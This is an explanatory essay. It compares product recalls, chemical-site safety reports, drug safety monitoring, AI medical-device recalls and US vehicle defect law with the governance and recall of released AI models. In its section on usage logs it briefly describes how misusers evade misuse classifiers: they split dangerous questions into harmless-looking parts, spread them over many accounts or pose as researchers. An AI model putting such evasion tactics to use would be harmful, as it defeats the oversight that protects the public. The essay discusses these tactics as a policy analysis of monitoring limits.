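# Product recall and post-market surveillance as models for governing released AI models

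## Hazards at a site and hazards in released products

A product recall retrieves, repairs or disables products that users already have. Manufacturers recall cars, medicines, toys and food, sometimes voluntarily and sometimes by order of a public authority. Recalls depend heavily on post-market surveillance, the continuing collection and study of information about a product's safety after its release. Testing before sale misses some hazards, so many countries have legal procedures for dealing with those found later.

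Regulators and companies have begun to talk about recalling AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, shut off two of its newest, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a US government order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the evidence did not justify "recalling a commercial model". Three months later Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). An AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The word "recall" fits some AI models well and others badly, depending mostly on who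 ends up holding a copy of the weights.

### Rules that attach to a place

Long before AI became a concern, legislators had two broad ways of dealing with industrial hazards. They could regulate the site of the hazard, or they could regulate the product and continue to oversee it after its release.

The European Union's rules on major chemical accidents are a good example of place-based regulation. They are named after Seveso, the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The version now in force, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), applies to an "establishment", meaning the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present above listed quantities. Operators of upper-tier sites, which hold larger quantities, must write a safety report.

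A safety report is a kind of site-bound safety plan, which an operator writes to control hazards at a particular facility and to which the authorities then hold it. The operator must show that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the measures needed to prevent them and limit their consequences. It must also show that it designed, built and maintains the plant with adequate safety, and that it has an on-site emergency plan. For a new site, the operator sends the report to the authority before construction or operation begins. The authority examines the report and, under European Union law, can prohibit the site from opening or continuing to operate where appropriate. The operator must review the report at least every five years, after a major accident on the site, and when new safety knowledge justifies it. The operator bears the burden of proof and must be able to prove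 to inspectors at any time that it has taken all necessary measures.

Member states counted 11,059 Seveso sites in 2022, about 43% of them upper-tier, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Inspectors should visit upper-tier sites every year and the others every three years, unless the authority bases its inspection programme on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. In practice, they visited about 65% of upper-tier sites at least yearly. Major industrial accidents averaged under 22 a year from 2019 to 2022, or fewer than one a year for every 500 sites (European Commission, 2025). This count alone doesn't show how many accidents the safety reports prevented.

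The Seveso rules rest on the assumption that the operator controls the hazard. The tanks, the valves and the staff all belong to one company, and an inspector can visit the site. In keeping with this assumption, the directive excludes the transport of dangerous substances by road, rail, water or air outside the site, so a tanker lorry that leaves through the gate is covered by other rules. Public authorities normally have to draw up an emergency plan for the area around an upper-tier site, but they can exempt a site from this requirement. The European Commission found that the most common reason for an exemption was that an accident's consequences would not reach past the site boundary or would pose no risk to people or the environment.

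### Rules that follow the product

An electric kettle made in a spotless factory with an excellent safety plan can still have a handle that works loose after six months of use. The hazard is then in thousands of kitchens, and the factory manager can do nothing about it from the factory. Post-market law deals with products that are already in other people's hands.

Suppose the maker's staff read customer complaints, notice that a dozen mention the handle, and start testing returned kettles. This is post-market surveillance. The maker then tells shops to clear the kettle from their shelves and stops shipping new ones. This is a withdrawal, which stops further supply of a product but doesn't reach the units users already have. In a recall, the maker writes to the kettle's owners and offers them a new handle or their money back. The broadest term is corrective measure, which means any step that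 removes or reduces a hazard in a released product, from a warning not to fill the kettle above a certain line, or a repair, up to a full recall. EU statutes define some of these terms more narrowly, which matters when an authority has to give a legally valid order.

A kettle maker faces problems that a chemical plant's operator does not. It may not know who bought its kettles, some owners have given theirs away, and others will ignore a recall letter. So the law has to make the maker keep checking for hazards after the sale, and has to give someone the power to act on kettles the maker no longer owns.

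### An AI developer's own safety plan

The main safety document at AI companies, the frontier safety framework, is more like the chemical plant's plan than anything in the kettle story. It sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what the developer will do if it finds them. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.) Around the time of an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

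Most of the frameworks use capability thresholds. The developer names a capability that would be dangerous, such as the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. The developer promises to tighten security around the weights and strengthen safeguards on use when a model comes near the threshold. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks also set conditions under which the company would halt its plans to release a model.

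The frameworks closely resemble Seveso safety reports in form. In each case, the company that runs the dangerous activity writes the document, names the worst things that could happen and describes the controls that should prevent them. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of the weights, an AI company's closest equivalent to the wall of a storage tank. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

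Developers' safety plans are mostly not reviewed by an authority that can reject them. Developers choose their own thresholds and rewrite their own text. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the list has since reached version 3.4. A promise that the developer can edit is weaker than a duty, though frequent revision can be a sign of care. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers and judged many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

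The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines both kinds of duty. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories must set risk tiers and acceptance criteria for their models, much as a site operator would. They must also monitor a model after release and, if the risk proves unacceptable, keep it off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. This monitoring is at an early stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information needed into data on where organisations deploy models, on how people use particular applications, and on incidents and effects. Researchers often have to piece the deployment data together from voluntary reports and surveys.

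### How a model reaches its users, and who can switch it off

It is clear who can shut down a chemical plant, but who can shut down an AI model depends on how the model reached the person using it.

The simplest route is a hosted model, one that runs on computers the developer or its cloud partners control, so that users reach it only through a service. Somebody typing into Claude's website has no copy of the model, only a connection to it, and the developer can cut the connection. This is what happened on 12 June 2026. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 in the afternoon, Eastern time, and Fortune (2026) reported that access to both models was gone by late that evening. For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall come to the same act, because turning off the service ends supply to new customers and use by old ones together. (Whatever text or code the model has already produced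 stays where it is.)

Developers also sell their models through the big cloud platforms, and the platform may then control access to the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 in two ways: through a platform on AWS that Anthropic operates, and through Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models from many developers (AWS, 2026). For Bedrock, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS staff run and the developer cannot enter. Anthropic therefore needed Amazon's help to cut off access there in June. In a status notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Amazon wrote that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access". Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, while AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft were still restoring it, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

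A copy can also go onto a customer's private network, where the developer cannot access it. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In a filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon argued that the company could try to disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations. Each side in the lawsuit has reason to describe the controls in its own favour. The two claims are partly compatible, since a developer might alter a model before handing it over and be unable to change or disable it afterwards.

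Other firms also build AI models into their products. Usually the product sends requests to the model over an API, a connection through which one program calls on another. After the June shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to check their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for such calls. The developer or the cloud platform can cut off a model used this way, and the product's maker can turn off the feature, but the person using the product may not know which model is behind it or why it has stopped working. If the product carries its own copy of the weights, say on a phone or in a car, the developer can't cut off the model, and any fix depends on whatever update the product's maker can push to the device.

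An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer. The developer can take the file down from its download page, which is a withdrawal in the plain sense given above, but it cannot turn off the copies people already have. Those copies can be stopped in few ways other than by the holder turning them off or a cloud company refusing to run them for a customer. The developer may not have a safety plan either. By December 2025, two companies well known for open-weight releases, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China, had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

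Stolen weights are even worse. The thief can run the model without the safeguards on the hosted version, and the developer may not know that a copy exists, in which case it has nobody to send a recall notice to.

### Four regimes and five steps

Four bodies of law already deal with hazards in products that have left their makers:

- In drug law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine before sale and goes on collecting reports of suspected side effects for as long as patients take it.
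- In US vehicle law, a car maker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, tell the owners and offer a repair.
- In aviation, an authority certifies each type of aircraft and can later issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in every aircraft, engine or part of that type.
- EU product safety law covers consumer goods in general, and the drafters of the AI Act took much of their vocabulary of withdrawal and recall from it.

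The agencies and procedures differ a good deal, but the work follows the same order. First, somebody has to notice the hazard, and somebody has to decide that it is a defect and not just bad luck or misuse. Somebody then has to choose a remedy, and if the maker will not act, an authority has to compel it. Finally, somebody has to check that the remedy is complete by measuring the completion rate, which is the share of recalled units that owners or makers have repaired, returned or disabled.

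*Certified Safe* (2024) describes an old case of a hazard in a released product. In 1937 the American firm S.E. Massengill shipped 633 crates of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid strep medicine, after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. About a month later doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. An American Medical Association laboratory tested the liquid for toxicity and found diethylene glycol, a deadly compound used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to find the shipments, although it did not gain broader legal powers until the next year, when Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They retrieved all 234 gallons that remained, but by then more than 100 people had died.

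## Noticing hazards that testing missed: drug safety monitoring

A basic toxicity test would have kept Elixir Sulfanilamide out of the shops. Drug makers now have to run such tests, followed by clinical trials in volunteers. Trials still miss some harms, usually because the harms are rare or slow to develop, or because patients use the medicine in ways that no trial allowed. Regulators look for these harms through pharmacovigilance, the post-market surveillance of medicines. Some of its methods would work on a released AI model, but others depend on facts about drugs and patients that have no counterpart in AI.

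### Why trials miss harms

Suppose a medicine causes liver failure in one patient out of every 10,000. Each patient has a 0.9999 chance of escaping it, so the chance that all n patients in a trial escape it is 0.9999 to the power n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the trial needs enough patients to bring that number down to 0.05:

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

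EUPATI's *Benefit-risk of medicines post approval*, a teaching page for patients, gives the rounded figure of 30,000. Dividing three by the frequency of the harm gives the approximate number of patients needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000, the rule gives 3,000 patients, as the Oxford physician Onakpoya (2017) explains in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*.

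Drug makers usually test on far fewer people than that. For drugs taken for months or years to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval. A group of that size has only a 14% chance of including at least one case of the liver failure above. In the same guidance, the FDA says it expects some risks of a rigorously tested drug to emerge only after approval, when tens of thousands or millions of people are taking it.

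One case isn't enough to show that a drug causes an illness, since people who take no medicine also fall ill. Researchers have to show that the illness is more common among patients on the drug than among those not taking it. With 1,000 participants, they have a better than 80% chance of detecting a side effect that doubles the rate of an illness from 5% to 10%, but only a 17% chance if the rate doubles from 1% to 2%. They could pool several trials for a larger sample, but Onakpoya notes that trial reports often leave out events that affect fewer than 2% of patients, even when the investigators recorded them.

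Harms that develop slowly are even harder to detect in testing. Of the 1,500 people, the FDA asks for 300 to 600 to take the drug for six months and only 100 to take it for a year. By the rule of three, a harm that takes a year to develop could affect 3% of long-term users and still have a one in twenty chance of appearing in none of the 100. Some drugs get less testing than that. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a paper that examined 84 medicines meant for long-term use and found that 14 had not been tested in at least 100 patients for twelve months.

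People also take medicines differently outside trials. Trial staff choose the participants, set the dose and check that people keep to it. After approval, some patients double the dose, mix the drug with alcohol or take it for a condition that nobody studied. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw lessons for testing AI from medicine and transport. They consider side effects from such uses, and those in groups that trials neglected, nearly impossible to anticipate before release.

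### Spontaneous reports and safety signals

Pharmacovigilance starts with a spontaneous report from someone who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient. The European Medicines Agency asks anyone with a suspected side effect to report it, even if they aren't sure the medicine caused it or the leaflet already lists it (*Reporting suspected side effects*, 2026). The reports go into EudraVigilance, the EU's database. The American equivalent, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), took in more than two million reports a year, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

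In March 2026 the FDA began merging FAERS and its databases for vaccines, medical devices, food and tobacco into one platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The seven old databases received about six million reports a year in total, and the FDA will now publish reports as they arrive instead of every quarter. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* that it was unclear how anyone would check the credibility of reports published immediately. Companies' reporting duties did not change.

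Spontaneous reports work best when the harm is unusual and soon follows the dose. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports to the US vaccine database helped to uncover myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17, the most affected group. Heart inflammation in a teenager days after an injection is unusual enough for a doctor to wonder whether the injection caused it.

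Staff cannot rely on spotting patterns by eye in millions of reports. They look for safety signals, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to investigate. A 2007 law requires the FDA to screen its database every two weeks and post a list of potential signals every quarter.

A common screening tool is the proportional reporting ratio. It takes the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular harm and divides it by the same share for all other drugs. The numbers in this example are invented:

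| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of any other harm | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 40 | b = 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 | 200,000 |

The formula is (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)). Liver failure makes up 40 of the 2,000 reports on drug X, or 2%, and 1,000 of the 200,000 reports on other drugs, or 0.5%, so the ratio is 0.02 / 0.005 = 4. One widely used rule of thumb is to investigate a possible link between a drug and a harm when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a chi-squared test (a check on whether chance could explain the gap) gives at least 4. Drug X easily meets all three criteria.

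The ratio is based only on reports, though, and the table does not show how many people took drug X. Forty cases would be alarming if 10,000 people took it, but if 50 million did, 40 might be fewer than expected without the drug. The FDA warns FAERS users that they cannot work out how often a harm occurs from the reports alone, partly because many harms go unreported.

The best-known measurement of under-reporting is a 2006 systematic review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir. In the median study, 94% of adverse reactions had gone unreported. If doctors report only 6% of reactions across all drugs and reaction types, the ratio still stays at 4, because all four cells shrink by the same factor. It also stays at 4 if doctors report reactions to drug X less often than reactions to other drugs, because a and b shrink in proportion to each other.

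The ratio misleads when doctors are unusually likely or unlikely to report a particular harm from a particular drug. Suppose three quarters of the doctors who reported liver failure on drug X had instead blamed it on alcohol and not reported it. Then *a* falls from 40 to 10, the ratio drops to about 1, and drug X looks like any other drug. Publicity has the opposite effect. If a newspaper story prompts 160 extra reports of liver failure on drug X, the ratio rises to about 18.5, though the drug is no more dangerous than before.

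A signal is a reason to investigate. Reviewers read the individual reports, check whether the harm began after the first dose and went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and look for other explanations. They also review the trials and the published research. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* says that a drug's appearance on the quarterly list does not mean the agency has found that the drug causes the harm. If the evidence supports the link, the FDA can require a change to the label, a programme to control the risk, or more data.

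Companies must also submit periodic reports, even when nobody has raised an alarm, that weigh the harms reported so far against what is known of the drug's use and benefits. In the EU, these are usually due every six months for the first two years on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. They catch gradual changes that no single report of harm would reveal, but the company that sells the drug does the analysis.

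### Vioxx and the search of health records

The best-known failure of this system involved a common harm, heart attacks. In May 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller from the American drug company Merck. Merck marketed it as gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Its users were often older people with arthritis, many of whom would have had heart attacks without it, so few doctors would think to blame a heart attack on the drug.

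Merck had an early warning that Vioxx might cause heart attacks. In the VIGOR trial, whose results came out in 2000, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller, for a median of nine months. Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, but 20 patients on it had heart attacks (the original journal article counted 17), against 4 on naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, much as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The FDA added the finding to the label in April 2002, and Merck continued to sell the drug.

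The answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck was running to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. It compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 people over three years. In the Vioxx group, 46 people had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo, or 1.50 against 0.78 per 100 patient-years (one patient-year is one patient followed for one year). Merck voluntarily took Vioxx off the market worldwide on 30 September 2004, more than five years after approval. The FDA has only limited power to order a drug recall. The first published report said that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use, but the journal corrected this in 2006 because of a statistical error.

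By then an estimated 20 million Americans had taken the drug. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues had meanwhile examined the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and hospital group. Among about 1.4 million members who had used painkillers of this type between 1999 and 2001, the odds of serious heart disease were about 1.6 times as high for patients on Vioxx as for patients on Celebrex, a close rival. The data had been on computer for years before the withdrawal, and a simple comparison would have revealed the link even if nobody had suspected one.

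Congress acted on this lesson in the same 2007 law that requires the two-weekly screening. It told the FDA to build a system for searching the health records of at least 100 million people, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the FDA's search programs on them and send back summary counts, so the FDA doesn't have to collect everybody's files. Because this active surveillance covers patients who took the drug and came to no harm, it gives the FDA the denominator that spontaneous reports lack.

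Even with health records, it can be hard to tell whether a drug causes a rare harm, as a case from November 2026 shows. GLP-1 drugs are the diabetes and weight-loss medicines that include Ozempic and Wegovy. A 2024 study linked them to NAION, a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve that can permanently damage sight in one eye. The FDA reviewed 126 randomised trials with more than 134,000 patients and found 15 probable cases, 10 among patients on GLP-1 drugs and 5 among comparison patients, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FDA warns popular weight-loss drugs may cause serious eye condition*. Those are rates of 6.4 and 3.8 cases per 100,000 patient-years. If the drugs had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. Both rates are within the normal range for people over 50, which is 2.3 to 10.2 according to The Medical Letter's *New Warning for GLP-1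 Receptor Agonists* (2026).

The FDA then examined the records of diabetes patients and found a statistically significant increase in risk compared with one class of older diabetes drugs, but not compared with another. It described the spontaneous reports as "challenging to interpret" because diabetes and high blood pressure can also cause the eye condition (PhillyVoice's *GLP-1 drugs must now carry warning labels* (2026)). Animal data did not reveal a mechanism either (Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026)). The agency still ordered a warning on every drug in the class, almost nine years after Ozempic went on sale in the United States. Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic, says the data do not establish cause and effect. Acting on weak evidence seems reasonable here because the injury is irreversible and a paragraph on a label is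 easy to add. The same evidence would hardly justify taking the drugs away from people who need them.

### Usage logs as surveillance data

Drug regulators struggle to find out how many people have taken a drug, but developers of hosted models, or their cloud partners, can count every request and calculate a true failure rate. A model that handles 10 million conversations a day reaches 30,000 in about four minutes, and a fault that occurs once in a million conversations turns up about ten times a day. When a new version comes out while people are still using the old one, the developer can compare the two in the same week, whereas a drug regulator has to search for an equally good comparison.

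The numerator is much harder to get, because a log contains the request and the answer but rarely what the person did next. A request for help with a friendly email to an elderly man about a money transfer looks the same in the log whether the sender is his daughter or a fraudster. Drug regulators have the opposite problem, since they see injuries but know little about doses. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose joining data on use and harm, for instance by linking incident reports to usage records. They think governments are best placed to do this because companies have little incentive to share their data.

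Developers can use automatic classifiers to search the logs for dangerous requests, but when serious misuse is rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose that 100 of a day's 10 million conversations involve serious misuse, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in a thousand. It produces 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, so staff need a second filter or enough time to check thousands of false alarms. Drug safety reviewers face a similar problem when they have many doubtful reports to assess.

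Logs are also deleted quickly. In 2025 OpenAI kept the logs it used to detect abuse of its API for up to 30 days by default, and eligible business customers could arrange for it to keep none. There are good reasons to delete logs, since people put medical details, business secrets and confessions into these systems. But a 30-day limit rules out studies like the one Graham's team did on Vioxx, which used years of records to answer a question nobody had asked when the records were made. To protect privacy, Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their data or analysing it in anonymised form. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, takes the second approach. A model summarises conversations, leaves out private details and sorts the summaries into groups, which staff then look at. A developer could keep such summaries for years after deleting the conversations, though they would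 help a later study only if they happened to include the right details.

Patients who suffer a side effect mostly want someone to know about it, but people who misuse AI models try to avoid notice. They can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, spread it over many accounts, or pretend to be researchers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while people are using them, including ways of monitoring use. For fifteen of the twenty, the underlying technology was already in commercial production. But Ansari judged that this readiness held only when users have low to medium skill and companies cooperate, and that no mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. The ratings are mostly his own judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

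Few reports of a drug's side effect might mean that doctors haven't noticed it, whereas few alarms about misuse of an AI model might mean that misusers have learned what triggers them. Dividing the alarms by the total number of conversations doesn't solve this, because the hidden cases are counted in that total as ordinary conversations.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what to count. The reporting ratio needs a category such as "liver failure", and doctors broadly agree on what liver failure is. AI developers need categories for harms like misinformation, manipulation or help with hacking, which are harder to define. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation to show the problem. Measuring it requires establishing whether the output is false, whether people believe it, and how it spreads, and each of these needs a different method. Models are also open-ended by design, so nobody can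 list in advance every use that might go wrong. Many lists of AI harms exist, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that most organisations still do not systematically set out the ways people might misuse their systems. Companies that classify the same conversation differently can't pool their counts, and they need pooled counts to detect rare harms.

Finally, the developer may not hold the logs. On a cloud service like Amazon Bedrock, it may see none of the requests. When another firm builds the model into an app, that firm holds the records of how people use the app. Stein and colleagues note that when people run open-weight models on their own hardware, the data holders are small and scattered, and nobody could easily collect the data at scale. These local copies send back no telemetry (automatic usage data), and Ansari treats them as a gap in coverage.

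### What developers and governments collect

In practice, developers watch mainly for abuse and choose what to publish. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report, for example, describes a criminal who used the company's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Such a report is closer to a doctor's published account of one patient than to a reporting ratio. It shows that the harm happens and gives other companies something to look for. But it has no denominator, which the company could supply, and no count of the cases the company missed.

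Governments collect less. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all at some point based rules or guidance for advanced models on the amount of computing used to train them, though the American order is no longer in force. Ansari found that none of these thresholds counted the computing used to run a model afterwards. Two articles of the EU's AI Act come closer to drug law. Article 72 covers monitoring after a product reaches the market and Article 73 covers reports of serious incidents, and both apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. For general-purpose models, the monitoring duty is in the Code of Practice.

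The nearest AI equivalent to FAERS's spontaneous reports is a handful of incident databases that civil society groups run, mostly from news stories and other public sources. They tend to miss incidents that journalists don't cover. Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could request from companies straight away, such as the number of users, total use by industry and region, and what people use an application for. They acknowledge that some of these are commercially sensitive. The list is still modest, and a regulator that knew total use by industry could at least turn a count of incidents into a rough rate.

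### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that reads scans and monitors that watch for an irregular heartbeat, have been under post-market surveillance for years. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the number on the US market in its title. Most were cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't require testing it on patients first.

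In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them, or 6.3%, had been recalled. Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a recall number with a device. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 events, covering about 935,000 units. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

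Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, which the researchers put at about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That comparison probably overstates the difference, because many of the AI devices were new, and one that the FDA cleared in 2023 could only have had an early recall by November 2024. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that about 3.4% of devices have a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. Even on these figures, about 40% of the five-year risk falls in the first year, so a regulator with limited staff has good reason to watch new products most closely.

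In the same study, devices whose makers reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that bigger companies have more devices in use, and so more people to notice a fault. The study did not adjust for the number of units in hospitals, so it lacks a denominator, as the drug regulator does. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

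A later study gives weaker support for the link with missing validation. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 were recalled after a median of 458 days. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. In the full statistical model, devices with no information on such a study had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect.

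Ren and colleagues linked the FDA's device reports to safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Two people sorted the notices into 27 standard categories of device problem and agreed well (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). AI developers have no shared scheme like this for conversations. Half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources were recalled, against 2.7% of the 826 that appeared in neither, so reports do carry information. But because so many devices appeared in neither source, they account for 22 of the 43 recalls. The researchers searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some matching reports.

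The most common type of problem among the recalled devices was how people used them, such as when staff did not operate the software as the maker expected. Premarket testing is bad at finding such problems, just as drug trials are bad at finding what happens when patients double the dose. Fixes are also easy to miss. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that makers did not label as recalls, and a developer who repairs a hosted model overnight does not need to label the repair at all.

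## Deciding that a product is defective and reporting it

A safety signal gives a regulator a reason to investigate, but someone must conclude that the product is defective before anyone has to repair or retrieve it. That conclusion requires a legal test for defects. Judges have been refining the test in US vehicle law since the 1970s, often in cases against General Motors (GM), and some of their reasoning applies well to AI models.

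### Two ways for a car to fail

Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a car maker must act if a vehicle breaches a federal safety standard, such as a rule on how much force a seat belt must withstand. It must also act if a vehicle contains a defect "related to motor vehicle safety", even if the vehicle meets every standard. Congress defined safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when an accident happens.

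The first trigger is checked against a published standard. An engineer clamps the belt into a machine, pulls, and reads off a number. The second trigger requires judgement, because nobody can write a standard for every hazard in advance. Senator Warren Magnuson, who chaired the committee behind the 1966 law, hoped people would apply "some commonsense" to the word "unreasonable". GM later argued that a faulty carburettor in its cars did not pose an unreasonable risk. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the commonsense approach and ruled against GM because the fault could start an engine fire.

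A maker that thinks its defect or breach is trivial can ask for an exemption. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the law, must publish a notice and let the public comment before it grants one.

### How many broken wheels make a defect

The leading case, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), concerned a three-piece wheel that GM offered on its pickup trucks from 1960 to 1965. GM fitted about 810,000 of them to some 200,000 trucks. In 1968 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote to NHTSA's predecessor about an accident in which one had failed. GM found 53 failures in its records and blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with camper bodies. Government engineers replied that 96% of the known failures had happened at loads below the wheel's design strength, and that the metal showed signs of manufacturing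 flaws.

In 1969 GM wrote to owners about the dangers of overloading, and then offered free replacement wheels for the roughly 50,000 trucks that carried campers or other special bodies. In November 1970 the agency ordered GM to notify the rest of the owners about the problem. GM refused, and the government sued. The government submitted sworn statements from 160 owners describing 436 wheel failures. A statistician estimated that it would have found 1,503 if it had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure.

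The appeals court held that a vehicle or part is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, and that normal operation includes any abuse the maker could reasonably foresee. It rejected the government's argument that a large number of failures was enough, whatever the cause, and GM's argument that only failures within the weight limits in the owner's manual should count. One of GM's lawyers had already told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". Failures from ordinary ageing, such as worn tyres and brake linings, don't count. The court also would not call a wheel defective for collapsing under four times its specified load.

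In a footnote, the judges explained that "significant" means any number that isn't trivial. They told courts to consider how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how much the part matters to the safe operation of the vehicle. The failures need not be a large share of the parts sold. The 436 reported failures came to about one wheel in 1,860, and the statistician's estimate came to about one in 540. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1987), the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. restated the test as a "non-de minimis" quantity, meaning one that isn't trivial.

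The court also held that the government does not have to explain why the wheels broke. Once the government shows a significant number of failures and rules out age and wear, the court presumes that the failures happened in normal use. The maker can then try to prove gross abuse, meaning abuse it could not have foreseen. This seems a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, because an agency could never show that each of several hundred trucks had always stayed within its limits.

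GM did get its trial, though, because some of the government's own witnesses described trucks loaded far above their limits. The judges hinted that GM might still lose. The trucks with these wheels had true weight limits of 5,500 to 6,700 pounds, but GM had put a plate on each one listing a maximum of 7,500, so an owner who relied on the plate could overload the truck. GM's warning letters didn't help its case either, because GM described the risks of overloading in them without admitting that the wheel had a defect.

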